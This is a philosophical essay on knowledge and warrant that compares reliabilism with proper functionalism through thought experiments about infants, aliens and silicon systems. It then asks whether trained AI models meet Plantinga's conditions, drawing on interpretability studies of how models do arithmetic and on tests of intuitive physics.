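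A reliabilist can use Tolly's condition to distinguish Billy from Zork without mentioning design. If the aliens plan to take Billy home next week, he could easily be on Earth, wrongly believing that a ball behind a sofa has ceased to exist. Zork will never leave his planet, so he could not easily make this mistake, and only he meets the condition.

This version of the story need not refute CI either. Tolly already reads CI as requiring the two subjects to have the same dispositions. A defender of CI could add that two environments are relevantly similar only if the subjects could easily end up in similar situations. Billy and Zork would then be in different environments, even though they are in the same room.

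The counterexample is clear only if Billy will stay on Zork's planet for life and could hardly have been anywhere else. But then he is like the Billy who never leaves the laboratory, and that is the version of the story in which his lack of warrant is least obvious.

### Sally

Boyce and Moon answer with a case about another infant, Sally, who lives in an ordinary home. In a week, the scientists will abduct her and keep her in their laboratory for life, where they will secretly destroy every red object that leaves her sight. They are so competent that they will almost certainly succeed. Today, a red ball rolls behind the couch, and Sally believes that it still exists.

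It seems obvious that Sally knows this. Yet she is in much the same position as the Billy who will leave the laboratory in a week. Both are right about hidden red objects now and will soon be wrong about nearly all of them. If Billy lacks warrant because of his future mistakes, Sally should lack it too.

This is a serious problem for Tolly's explanation. If next week's mistakes are close enough to count, his condition implies that Sally does not know there is a ball behind the couch. If they are not close enough, the condition does not explain why Billy lacks warrant. A reliabilist might look for another difference between the children. For instance, Billy would be wrong today if the laser jammed, while Sally's belief does not depend on any such device. But even if the laser is as dependable as the couch, Billy still does not seem to know.

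Boyce and Moon concede that people feel more inclined to credit Billy with knowledge if he will never leave the laboratory. They say this may be because he forms his belief reliably, which makes it better in one respect. They do not think anyone has a clear intuition that the belief has warrant. They argue that on reflection we should deny that it does, because it is still a coincidence that he is right.

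### Coincidence and explanation

Boyce and Moon develop this idea in their later chapter. Two friends who run into each other at a market have met by coincidence, even if each had a good reason to be there. If they had arranged to meet, it would not be a coincidence, because the arrangement would explain why they were there at the same time. Similarly, a birth defect explains why Billy thinks the ball is gone, and a laser explains why it is gone, but nothing explains why his belief and the facts agree. If Zork's species evolved its response because the particles vanish, that explains why he is right.

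Boyce and Moon call their theory explanationist proper functionalism. It requires that some of the faculties that produce or sustain a warranted belief are aimed at truth, and that they arrive at the truth because they are working properly, in a way that is due to a good design plan. Only some of the faculties must meet this condition, because certain malfunctions are harmless. Suppose a drug disables the mechanism that would have closed a sleepy man's eyes, and he sees from the clock that it is midnight. He knows the time despite the malfunction, because his eyesight is working properly.

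Tolly's example of Liz is harder for Boyce and Moon. Liz takes some hard blows to her eye sockets, which change her retinas and brain so that she can distinguish twice as many shades of color as anyone else. Her new beliefs about shades are reliable, and she seems to have gained knowledge through an injury. Boyce and Moon reply that whether she has knowledge depends on what the injury did. They agree that she does if it let more information into her eyes and the healthy visual areas of her brain adapted to it as they are supposed to. They deny that she does if the blows also rearranged those areas at random and the new arrangement represents colors accurately only by luck, however reliable she is from then on.

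They defend the second verdict by comparing Liz's brain to a clock. As a prank, Gloria's sister spins the hands of an accurate clock and hangs it back on the wall without checking it. By luck, the hands land on the right time and the clock keeps running. Gloria looks at it a moment later and believes that it is almost noon, but she does not seem to know this. Suppose instead that she first looks at the clock when it is almost three. By then the clock has been right for hours and could not easily be wrong, but it would be odd if she could get knowledge just by arriving later. Boyce and Moon conclude that a reliable method is not enough for knowledge. Something also has to explain why forming the belief in that way led to the truth. They think nothing explains this for Gloria, for Liz in the second version or for Swampman.

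The comparison gives Boyce and Moon some support, but less than they need. Suppose Gloria's sister had checked the clock after spinning it, seen that it was right and left it alone. Gloria would then seem to know the time. Similarly, Liz might match paints and fabrics for several months and find that her judgments about shades are correct. She would have stopped trusting them if they had been wrong, so it would no longer be mere luck that she relies on an accurate sense. Boyce and Moon mention Graham's suggestion that such feedback could give her altered visual system a new function. Tolly notes that a reliabilist who wants a delay before Liz has knowledge could instead require a good track record. Both sides can therefore say that Liz eventually has knowledge, and they disagree mostly about her first few beliefs.

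Boyce and Moon also claim that the explanation has to involve proper function. They support this with the case of Micha, who sees what looks like a vase on a pedestal. It is a hologram, but the pedestal projects an image of whatever is inside it, and a real vase is hidden there. Micha's belief that there is a vase in front of him is true, and not by coincidence, since the real vase causes the image. But he does not seem to know that a vase is there. The case is also meant to refute the view that knowing something is just believing it because it is true. Bogardus and Perrin (2023), who hold that view, have published a reply.

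If Micha lacks knowledge, then some explanations of why a belief is true are of the wrong kind, but that doesn't show that only proper function provides the right kind. One could say instead that people normally see a vase by light from the vase itself, and that Micha's method would fail almost anywhere else. Boyce and Moon's account does fit all three cases, Micha, Sally and Billy, which is a point in its favor.

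The cases do not refute every version of CI. If "in the same way" covers only what happens inside two believers on one occasion, and "similar environments" covers only their immediate surroundings, CI is probably false. Even a reliabilist has reason to treat Zork differently from a Billy who is going home next week. If CI also requires the believers to face similar possibilities, the counterexample depends on a Billy who will never leave, and for that case Boyce and Moon rely more on their theory of coincidence than on intuition.

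They originally argued that their intuitions were more trustworthy than intuitions about Swampman because they were "closer to home". That is true of the case of an infant who thinks a ball is behind a screen, but not of an abducted infant on a planet of vanishing red spheres. Richmond remarks in *What really lives in the swamp* that philosophers of science find it unclear what we should learn from creatures like Swampman, and the same doubt seems to apply to Zork.

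### A silicon child

Suppose we replace Zork with a child from a silicon species native to the planet. The child uses the same algorithm as Billy, with the same amount of noise. It sees a particle go behind the screen and believes that the particle has ceased to exist. The reasons for crediting Zork with knowledge apply just as well to this child, because its response is normal for its kind and suits its planet, and it is no coincidence that the child is right. Nothing about Billy has changed, so there is no new reason to credit him with knowledge.

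The silicon child weakens the counterexample to CI. Boyce and Moon could stipulate that Billy and Zork form their beliefs by physically identical processes, but the processes in the child and Billy differ physically. Someone who thinks that material matters could therefore say that the two form their beliefs in different ways, so CI does not apply. By Lyons's standard, which compares algorithms and their parameters, the two still form their beliefs in the same way, and the counterexample works as well as before.

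Comparing four children who watch the same particle vanish shows what the verdicts depend on. The last column gives the verdict of a simple reliabilist, who thinks being right in all the nearby cases is enough for warrant. Tolly says only that it is necessary.

| Child | Proper functionalist | Simple reliabilist |
|---|---|---|
| Human with the defect, going home next week | No warrant | No warrant |
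| Human with the defect, staying for life | No warrant | Warrant |
| Silicon native, working as it is supposed to | Warrant | Warrant |
| Silicon child just created there by lightning, staying for life | No warrant | Warrant |

None of these verdicts would change if we swapped which children were human and which were silicon. The two theories disagree about the second and fourth children, who are reliably right but have no design plan that accounts for their reliability.

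Silicon might matter indirectly if it made a child easier to move. Suppose engineers built the child and could easily have sent it to Earth. It is then like the traveler who might land among fake barns, and on Tolly's condition its possible mistakes on Earth count against its belief about the particle. If the engineers could easily have sent only an exact copy, it is less clear whether the copy's mistakes should count against the original.

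### What follows if the ways differ

CI does not imply that a subject who forms a belief differently lacks warrant. That inference would be like arguing that because all beagles are dogs, an animal that is not a beagle is not a dog. CI*, the mirror image of CI, does not help, because it too applies only to subjects who form a belief in the same way.

When something red and round goes behind a screen, the healthy Billy of the first case believes that it is still there, and Zork believes that it is gone. If Boyce and Moon are right, both have knowledge, although they respond to the same sight in opposite ways.

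Two silicon systems might watch an ordinary ball roll behind a screen on Earth. One believes that the ball is behind the screen because its sensor detects the ball there. The other believes this because a random number generator produced an even number. Neither forms its belief as a human infant would. The first system may well know where the ball is, if its sensor is accurate and it meets any other conditions for knowledge. The second does not know, although its belief is also true. CI cannot explain this difference, because it does not apply to either system.

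Even if CI is false, and forming beliefs as humans do does not guarantee warrant, it could still be good evidence of warrant. If a silicon system forms beliefs about hidden balls exactly as healthy infants do, and works in ordinary houses where balls do not vanish, it will usually be right. A reliabilist may need to know little more than this, but a proper functionalist will also want to know why the system forms beliefs in this way and whether it is supposed to.

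## Design plans and proper function in artificial systems

Nobody can say how Swampman, a creature formed by chance, is supposed to work, but engineers usually write specifications for the machines they build. On a proper functionalist view, a manufactured silicon system may therefore have a better claim to knowledge than Swampman, even though Swampman is made of flesh and blood. The claim is clearest for a machine whose makers chose each of its responses. Many AI systems instead acquire their responses through training, and their makers may not know all of those responses.

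### Circumstance, response and purpose

*Warrant and Proper Function* first describes a design plan as a set of pairs, each matching a circumstance with the appropriate response. Plantinga then adds a purpose to each pair, because a response is appropriate only if it serves some end. In one of his examples, a car's thermostat should open when the coolant reaches 200°F. The purpose is presumably to stop the engine from overheating.

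A silicon hand that identifies objects by touch might have a similar triple in its plan. When its sensors register a surface that barely gives way, the system should come to believe that the object is hard, and the purpose of this response is to give it a true belief. If the makers had included the same response to the same surface only to impress buyers, the belief would not meet Plantinga's requirement that the relevant part of the plan aim at truth.

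A design plan covers only some circumstances. It may specify that a radio's circuit breaker should trip during a moderate electrical surge, but not how the radio should work at the bottom of the Mindanao Trench. Plantinga uses "max plan" for everything a thing would do in any circumstances, given its present structure and the laws of nature. A max plan includes what the thing does when it is broken, and it contains no purposes. He imagines designing a refrigerator that happens to squawk loudly when a screwdriver touches a certain wire. The squawk is part of the max plan but not the design plan, and it is not a malfunction.

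Plantinga lists computers among the things that have design plans, along with cars and linear accelerators. He says the central cases involve conscious designers, so a factory-made machine is a better example than a human being. If one of its chips is defective, the chip fails to meet a specification. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, explains why Swampman's parts have no such standard to meet on one common view of functions. Lalor imagines having a heart attack just as lightning creates his physical duplicate. Both clutch their chests, but only Lalor has something wrong with him, because the duplicate's heart isn't supposed to do anything. Plantinga, by contrast, thinks it natural to say that Swampman's heart could malfunction.

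A design plan is not enough for warrant, because the plan can be bad. Plantinga imagines a well-meaning but incompetent angel who tries to design creatures with true beliefs and fails. Their minds work exactly as designed, but nearly all their beliefs are false, and the few true ones are not knowledge. A careless engineer could build a silicon system with the same defect.

### What fixes the plan of a trained system?

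The designer of a radio decides what each circuit does. Engineers who train a neural network choose its general layout, a set of examples and a measure of error. The network's weights are numbers that determine how strongly its units affect one another. A learning procedure adjusts these weights to reduce the error, without anyone choosing the resulting responses one by one.

Plantinga notices a small-scale version of this problem. Someone might design a refrigerator and find that it works differently than they expected, because they misjudged how something built that way behaves. He says that a more complete account would need further distinctions to settle whether the refrigerator is working according to its plan, but he does not supply them. Trained systems usually have this same mismatch between how the designer expected them to work and how they do work.

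One option is to look at the makers' intentions. If a company wants its chatbot to give true answers, that settles the chatbot's purpose but leaves largely open how it is supposed to arrive at those answers. The company might settle this too by approving what training has produced. In a note to his reply to Feldman and Sosa, Plantinga says that in some cases "a certain max plan gets adopted as a design plan". Engineers who test a trained system, approve of the results and release it seem to have done this, at least for the responses they tested. It is harder to say that they have adopted the system's answers to questions nobody thought to ask.

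Another option is the training objective, the measure of error that the learning procedure reduces. It is explicit, but it may not match what the makers want. Plantinga remarks that programmers are familiar with this gap, since a computer does what they tell it even when they wanted something else.

Ruth Millikan's account explains a thing's function by its history. She defends it by arguing that a thing's present abilities do not determine its function, since it may be unable to perform that function. A badly malformed heart is still supposed to pump blood. In Graham's simple version, a heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and that heart exists partly because they did.

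*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends this kind of account to language models. It treats training as artificial selection, in which the weights evolve under pressure to reduce error and so acquire functions. It also notes that mutations in evolution are random, whereas the learning procedure changes weights in the direction that lowers the error. This difference does not seem very important. On Millikan's account, a feature's function depends on why the feature is still there, which can be because it was useful, however it first arose.

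A more serious difficulty is that selection seems to require competing variants. Graham describes a broader account, proposed by Justin Garson, in which things can acquire functions by persisting as well as by reproducing. For example, some neurons in a brain survive because of what they do, while others die off. But Garson's account still requires a population, and training often involves just one network whose weights change a little at a time. We could treat parts of the network as the competitors, or we could follow Nicholas Shea, who counts learning from feedback as a source of functions in its own right. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies Shea's idea to language models. On this approach, a behavior succeeds when it has the kind of outcome that helped to establish it. A frog snaps at small black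 things because they have usually been flies, so it fails if it catches something else.

Graham now prefers the organizational theory, on which functions come from self-maintenance. A heart pumps blood, which keeps the animal alive, and the animal in turn maintains its heart. Once this has gone on regularly enough not to be an accident, pumping blood is the heart's function. A part needs no ancestors or competitors to have a function, but it must belong to a self-organizing system with differentiated parts. Graham says the theory allows for functions in an android like Data from *Star Trek*, or even in a society like South Korea's, if these are systems of that kind.

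Unlike Data, an ordinary language model does not repair its chips or keep its power on by giving correct answers, at least not directly. The company, its customers and the model may together form a system that maintains itself, but the model would contribute by satisfying customers. True answers would help only to the extent that customers wanted them and could recognize them.

The accounts therefore disagree about which silicon systems have functions:

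| System | Makers' intentions | Selection | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model that has finished training but has had no users | Has functions | Has functions, if training counts as selection | No functions |
| A self-repairing robot that lightning has just created | No functions | No functions | No functions yet |
| The same robot after a year of keeping itself running | No functions | Has functions for what it has learned, on Garson's version | Has functions |

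Millikan would probably reject the entry for Garson. According to Lalor, Millikan thinks real learning cannot begin in a creature with no evolutionary history. If that is right, training might not give a neural network functions either, unless its designers' purposes can take the place of evolution.

Graham can answer the Swampman objection because, on his theory, Swampman acquires functions once his heart and eyes have helped keep him alive for a while. Graham thinks Swampman knows very little before then anyway, since his apparent memories are false and, at the first moment, no light from his surroundings has reached his eyes. Lalor, who is concerned with what thoughts are about rather than with warrant, thinks a single encounter with a fly might be enough for Swampman to have a thought about it. He also imagines a process that moves Swampman from planet to planet and leaves him on one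 that suits his abilities. Engineers do something similar when they try a trained system in several jobs and keep it only in those it does well. The match between the system's abilities and its surroundings is then no coincidence, even if the abilities arose by luck.

The source of a plan also affects whether the plan can be bad. Only a designer can give something a function it has never been able to perform, because on the selection and self-maintenance accounts, a thing has a function only if it, or something it came from, has performed that function before. Graham concludes that a process with the function of reliably forming true beliefs will do so whenever it works normally in normal conditions. The angel's creatures could not have this function on these accounts, since their minds were never reliable.

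A process can be useful without being reliable. Graham's example is sperm, whose function is to fertilize eggs although hardly any of them do. A training procedure might likewise strengthen a process because that process produced true beliefs slightly more often than the alternatives did. The process would then have the function of producing true beliefs, but not the function of producing them reliably, which Graham thinks warrant requires.

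### Igor, Sam and an ability nobody planned

Feldman's case of Igor is a problem for any view that ties warrant to a designer's plan. Igor's makers forgot to make him consider several examples before generalizing, and he does so only because of a brain lesion. According to Boyce and Moon, Feldman thinks that Igor's departure from his design is no reason to think his conclusions lack warrant.

In his reply to Feldman, Plantinga says he is running out of time, skips Igor, and turns to twins whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described. The twins had severe cognitive impairments, but they could see at a glance that 111 matches had fallen on the floor, and apparently whether a six-digit number was prime. Feldman thought they had this knowledge because they departed from their design plan. Plantinga answers that their plan may simply differ from other people's, as Mozart's may have. This answer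 doesn't work for Igor, because we know what his makers planned and that the lesion made him depart from it.

Plantinga's treatment of other cases is more useful. Suppose a small rock falls on a radio, which then picks up more stations with less static. The radio serves its purpose, but not in the way its designer planned. Plantinga thinks it works properly only in an extended sense. He says much the same about William Hasker's example of Geoffrey, a man whose random mutation has left him blind but able to find his way by sensing magnetic fields. On Plantinga's view, Geoffrey knows where he is in one sense but not in another.

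Igor can be said to know things in the same extended sense if his makers wanted him to reason well and merely forgot a part. We can't say this if they wanted him to generalize hastily, because the lesion then defeats their purpose as well as their design. But Igor's conclusions seem just as good in either case, so how carefully he reasons seems to matter much more than what his makers wanted.

The case of Sam supports the other side. Sam's brain lesion gives him many absurd beliefs, along with the true belief that he has a brain lesion. The process that produces this true belief never goes wrong, yet he does not seem to know that he has a lesion. Boyce and Plantinga add that he might even have plenty of evidence against the belief that the lesion prevents him from considering. Plantinga says that producing this belief is not part of Sam's design plan, but either an unintended by-product,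 like the refrigerator's squawk, or something that happens when his brain is damaged.

A simple reliabilist has to say that Igor and Sam both have warranted beliefs, and a strict proper functionalist has to say that neither does. Most people will want to treat the two cases differently. The obvious difference is that Igor's lesion makes him respond better to evidence, whereas Sam would believe he had a lesion whatever his evidence was. This difference plays no role in the simple form of either theory.

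Now suppose that engineers train a silicon system to judge from photographs how ripe apples are. After some months, somebody notices that it can also tell whether an apple has a worm inside, and that it is right 98 percent of the time. Nobody planned this ability. If the system has beliefs about worms, whether they have warrant may depend on where the ability came from:

1. Apples with worms ripen early, so detecting worms improved the system's judgments of ripeness, and training strengthened the process that detects them.
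2. Detecting worms made no difference during training. The ability was a side effect of something else that the system learned.
3. A hardware fault after training changed some of the weights, and the ability appeared.

A reliabilist can treat all three versions alike. On the selection account, the system detects worms through proper function only in the first version. The engineers did not have worms in mind, but Plantinga allows a process to have both an immediate function and a more remote one. The kidneys, for example, remove waste and so help keep the body alive. Detecting worms could similarly be the system's immediate function and judging ripeness its remote one. If only the engineers' intentions count, the system at best has knowledge in the extended sense.

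The third version resembles Igor's case if the fault happened to correct a flaw in how the system used its photographs. A case closer to Sam's would be a faulty memory chip that fills a system with absurd beliefs and also makes it believe that it has a faulty memory chip. Every system with this fault has that true belief, but none seems to know it. A system that formed the same belief through a diagnostic circuit, which its makers installed to test the chip, would seem to know it. A proper functionalist can explain the difference by saying that only the circuit is supposed to report faults. A reliabilist could point out that the circuit can indicate either that the chip is faulty or that it is working, whereas the fault can produce only the belief that it is faulty.

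In the second version of the apple case, suppose the engineers discover what the system can do and start selling it as a worm detector. Plantinga accepts that a thing can acquire a new design plan, as when someone rewires a refrigerator to keep food warm. The system's later beliefs about worms could then have warrant even though nothing inside it has changed. It is more plausible that the engineers' tests make the difference, since it would be strange if a decision to sell the system could turn true beliefs into knowledge. The engineers kept the ability because it was accurate, so it is no longer just luck that the system relies on an accurate process.

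Planning an ability may not be enough either. In *Another Counterexample to Plantinga's Proper Functionalism*, the philosophy blogger exapologist (2010) summarizes a further case from Feldman. A designer gives someone a faculty that spontaneously produces true beliefs about prime numbers whenever she hears the word "prime". Her beliefs meet all of Plantinga's conditions, but they seem to have little warrant. An engineer could easily build the same faculty into a silicon system. A proper functionalist might reply that the belief that a ball is hard also arises automatically from a sensation, and we count that as knowledge. This reply has some force, but the belief about the ball is at least a response to the ball.

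### Putting one answer through the four conditions

Suppose a user asks a language model for the capital of Poland, and it answers "Warsaw". Suppose also that the model believes this, although whether it does is a separate question. Plantinga's conditions are proper function, an aim at truth, a good design plan and the right environment.

The model seems to meet the first condition, at least if it can get a design plan from its makers or its training. Its hardware is sound, and it is doing what training shaped it to do. But Plantinga thinks a design plan also determines how firmly to hold a belief. Someone who reads about a 53-car accident in an unreliable newspaper should be less sure that it happened than that 2 + 1 = 3. If a model's plan covers confidence in this way, a model is not working properly when it is as sure of an obscure village's founding date as of Poland's capital.

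The second condition is harder. Most language models begin with pre-training, in which they learn to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a large body of text. Williams argues that this disposes them to produce probable text, not true text. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people have heard the news and most still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" is now wrong, although it still predicts what most people write. Pre-training does not correct a model for choosing the most likely next word when that word makes the sentence false.

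If the model is designed only to predict text, its answer about Warsaw lacks warrant even when it is true. Plantinga says the same about a patient's belief that she will recover, if her mind makes her overconfident because this helps her survive. Her mind is working properly, but the part that produces the belief does not aim at truth.

One reasonable objection to treating language models this way is that evolution does not select for true beliefs as such either. Our ancestors left more descendants partly because they were right about where the food and the predators were, so our perceptual beliefs may aim at truth as a means to survival. Being right might likewise be a means to predicting text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that models sometimes represent the positions on a game board because this helps them predict what comes next. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*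 (2024) discusses Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that a model may infer the standards of correctness for some subjects during training.

The comparison is better for some subjects than for others. In records of a board game, the moves depend on where the pieces are, so a model that is wrong about their positions will predict badly. But a model can predict text about capital cities well just by following what people write, even if they are all mistaken. Plantinga allows different parts of one design plan to have different purposes, so some of a model's processes might aim at truth while others do not.

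Judging a system by its makers' intentions may give a different result. A company might use text prediction only as a means of building a system that answers questions correctly. The system would then be aimed at truth, and its false answers would reveal a poor design, like the angel's. On the selection account, the same system's function would be to predict text, and it would be performing that function well.

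Further training can change the aim. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use these preferences to train a second network that scores answers. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Williams notes that this selects answers for what they mean and not just for how probable the words are. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* adds that the people giving feedback may be judging whether an answer is true, or some other quality.

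Whether a model's design plan aims at truth depends greatly on which quality its raters judge. Plantinga imagines beings from Alpha Centauri who redesign our minds for aesthetic purposes. Our beliefs would then lack warrant even if our old design plan aimed at truth, because warrant depends on the current plan. Similarly, raters who prefer pleasant answers may give a model a plan that does not aim at truth. If raters check each answer against a good atlas and reward only correct ones, it is much more plausible that the model's process for naming capitals aims at truth. But raters who have not heard about the capital's move to Kraków will still reward "Warsaw", because they reward agreement with their own judgment, which leads to truth only as far as they are well informed.

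Plantinga's third condition requires that beliefs from the relevant part of the design plan have a high probability of being true. Suppose a model is right about 99 percent of capitals but only 41 percent of the founding dates of villages. If one part of the plan governs both, and the model answers equally many questions of each kind, it is right 70 percent of the time, which may be too low for any of its answers to have warrant. If a separate part governs capitals, the answer "Warsaw" easily meets the condition. Plantinga denies that he has to say exactly which faculties there are, but whether "Warsaw" meets his condition depends on how the model's faculties are divided.

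The fourth condition concerns the environment for which the model's faculties were designed. Graham points out that a conscious designer can choose a purpose, a way of working and the intended circumstances independently. A company could therefore intend a model for hospitals even if its training text came mostly from casual websites. On the selection account, however, the normal conditions are those in which the process worked when training established it, so a hospital might not be among them.

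For a model that learns from text, the right environment presumably also includes writers who know their subject. Plantinga holds that the human tendency to believe what others say works well only when they know the truth and are willing to tell it. A child whose confused parents teach him mostly falsehoods does not know the occasional truth they pass on. If a model had learned about capitals from similarly confused writers, its answer "Warsaw" might be true by luck. Most people who write about Poland's capital know what it is, so the ordinary answer "Warsaw" seems to meet this condition.

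A model's training text describes the world at a particular time. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and moves it back a year later, and that nobody updates the model. It answers "Warsaw" throughout, and its answer becomes true again at the end, as a stopped clock's reading does. A person who missed both announcements would be in the same position, and it is not obvious that she would lack knowledge. Plantinga discusses a similar case, in which someone hears on the news that a general has been assassinated but misses a retraction and then a retraction of the retraction. He says it can be extremely difficult to decide whether such a person knows. Developers can avoid this problem by connecting a model to an external source of information, an arrangement that *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) mentions. If the model looks up the capital in an up-to-date source, its answer no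 longer depends on the capital being the same as when the training text was written.

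## How present AI models reach their answers, compared with people

Whether a model's answer "Warsaw" has warrant depends partly on how the model arrived at it. Researchers can record the activity of every unit in an artificial network and change that activity to see how it affects the answer, which they can rarely do with people. Their clearest results concern simple tasks such as addition, which psychologists have also studied in people.

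### Adding two numbers

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, used two paths through its network to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path computed roughly how large the sum was, the other computed its last digit exactly, and the network then combined the two results. For example, if the rough path placed the sum between 88 and 97 and the exact path gave a last digit of 5, the sum could only be 95. This process differs both from recalling a memorized answer and from the method people learn at school, which is to add the units, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

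When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. They suggest it learned to explain addition from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of adding. We therefore can't rely on Claude's own account to find out whether it adds as people do. The researchers also warn that their technique captures only a fraction of the network's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what they see may be an artifact of the technique. Claude may have other ways of adding that they missed.

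People do not all add in the same way either. *Non-adaptive strategy selection in adults with high mathematical anxiety* (Ashkenazi and Najjar, 2018) reports a study in which 48 university students added two-digit numbers in their heads and described their method after each sum. The students reported adding column by column in 56 percent of trials, for example by working out 72 + 46 as (2 + 6) + (70 + 40). In other trials they rounded a number and corrected the result, or pictured the sum written out on paper. They used the column method less when the units added up to ten or more. On those sums, students with little anxiety about mathematics used it 50 percent of the time, and very anxious students 27 percent. The students were selected for high or low anxiety, so the figures may differ for adults in general.

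Response times give some independent support for these reports. Klein, Willmes and colleagues (2010), in *Categorical and continuous*, had 17 men in a brain scanner choose between two possible answers to each of 96 sums. The men took longer as the sum of the tens digits grew and, separately, as the sum of the units digits grew, as we would expect if people deal with the columns one at a time. Adults also look for shortcuts. Neth and Payne (2025), in *Decade effects in mental addition*, found that people add lists of numbers more easily when some of the numbers make a round total, and that they choose the order of adding to use these totals.

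People can also use cues like the two that Claude combines. *Evidence for Automatic, Stimulus Driven, Arithmetic Processing of Single-digit Multiplication Problems* reports that people reject 6 × 4 = 23 faster than 6 × 4 = 22, apparently because 23 is odd and the right answer is even. *Brain-mechanistic responses to varying difficulty levels of approximate solutions to arithmetic problems* reports that people doing approximate arithmetic responded faster when the numerical gaps were wider, which suggests a sense of rough size. But these tasks involve checking or estimating an answer, so they don't show that anyone works out 36 + 59 by combining a rough total with an exact last digit.

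Claude's mistaken account of its own method may have a human parallel. People often report that they simply remembered the answer to a sum, as the participants in *Give or Take* did for 63 percent of their additions. In *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) argue that adults adding numbers from 1 to 4 may be counting so fast that they are unaware of it. Their evidence is that response times rise steadily with the size of these very small sums, but not with the size of slightly larger ones. Other psychologists maintain that adults retrieve the answers from memory. If Thevenot and Barrouillet are right, people can also be wrong about their own methods, and the figures from Ashkenazi and Najjar's students deserve some caution.

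On short sums, Claude and most adults match at the level of inputs and outputs, since both usually get the right answer. At the level of algorithms, Claude differs from someone who adds column by column. But so does a student who works out 36 + 59 by rounding 59 up to 60, adding 36 and taking away 1, and nobody doubts that she can know the answer is 95. CI does not carry warrant from the column adder to either the student or Claude.

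A more recent paper, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), identifies some of the steps in more detail in a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model whose weights are public. The researchers asked it questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months as points around a circle, where we might expect it to move six steps around to reach the answer.

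They showed this by copying internal activity from one run of the model into another. When they copied the relevant activity from a run on "6 + 8 =" into a run on a different question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied activity from the August question into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. They suggest that the model does not represent hundreds when working with months. The same 28 units in one layer do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. These units fall into clusters that track the sum in cycles of different lengths. For example, a cycle of two shows whether the sum is odd or even, and a cycle of ten shows its last digit.

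With intervals of up to twelve months, the model got 82 percent of the month questions right. It did worse when it had to go past December. Feucht and colleagues also looked at questions it got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October. In 63 percent of their interventions, they found that the model had computed the correct sum, in this case 30, but had failed to turn it into the right month. Someone who saw only the wrong answer could not tell which step had failed.

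A person might answer the August question by adding 8 and 6 and subtracting 12, or by counting through the months on her fingers. At that level of description, the model's method is closer to the first. But the model adds by combining cycles of different lengths, while the person who adds may simply remember that 8 + 6 is 14. Lyons's standard includes basic operations, so by that standard even this person and the model use different algorithms.

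A method that works for small numbers may also fail for large ones, whereas column addition works for numbers of any length. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) describes an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, which the researchers trained further on arithmetic. In the model's internal activity, they could detect the last digit of each number it was adding, but almost no trace of the last digit of the sum. Even after they improved these representations, the model's accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits. They conclude that training can give a model an orderly representation of numbers without giving it a rule for adding them. They also acknowledge that testing with longer numbers doesn't separate the model's ability to represent the numbers from its ability to add them.

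Larger models also had trouble with long numbers. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave several models pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits to add and told them to write just the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Some errors came from shifting one number a few places relative to the other, and others from carrying wrongly when a column added up to 9 or 10. Together, these two mistakes explained 87.9 percent of the errors made by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 percent of those made by GPT-5 and 92.4 percent of those made by Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which have since had successors.

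When language models make carrying errors in arithmetic, the errors could come from either of two methods. One is the column method, since a child who uses it carelessly makes the same mistakes. The other is estimation. Models write their answers from left to right, and a digit on the left can depend on a carry from the right. A model that only estimates what is happening further right will go wrong mainly in borderline cases, where a small error in the estimate changes the carry.

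The carrying errors behave much like noise, one of Lyons's parameters. Bie and colleagues found that they occur largely independently of one another. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability *p*, it does all *n* of them correctly with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 2 percent, for example, it would do 10 borderline carries without a mistake about 82 percent of the time, and 30 about 55 percent of the time.

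People also make mistakes in mental addition, so these failures don't show that the models add less well than people do. The students in Ashkenazi and Najjar's study, who had no paper, got between 73 and 84 percent of their two-digit sums right, depending on the group and the type of sum. Few of them could have added two 100-digit numbers in their heads.

### Objects that go out of sight

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapts the kind of test that Baillargeon and colleagues gave infants and applies it to V-JEPA, a neural network from Meta that learns by predicting the missing parts of videos. One part of V-JEPA converts a video into a more abstract representation, and another part predicts the representation of whatever is missing, rather than its individual pixels.

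The researchers showed the trained network part of a video, had it predict what would come next, and compared the prediction with the network's representation of what did come next. They called the size of the error "surprise". They used pairs of videos that were alike except that one showed something physically impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The network passed a pair if its surprise was higher for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50 percent.

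V-JEPA scored 98 percent on the IntPhys test set, 66 percent on GRASP and 62 percent on InfLevel. Twenty untrained networks of the same design scored near chance. On questions about whether hidden objects persist, a smaller version of V-JEPA averaged 86, 71 and 72 percent on the three sets, while untrained networks averaged between 51 and 54 percent. The smaller version did no better than untrained networks on whether objects collide realistically or can pass through each other.

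Garrido and colleagues also compared V-JEPA with people whom other researchers had recruited online. On a separate set of IntPhys videos, V-JEPA did at least as well as the people. Both did worse when the impossible event happened behind a screen, and for these events, the conditions that people found hard tended to be hard for V-JEPA too. This may mean that V-JEPA and people process the videos in similar ways, or just that it is harder for anyone to tell what is happening behind a screen.

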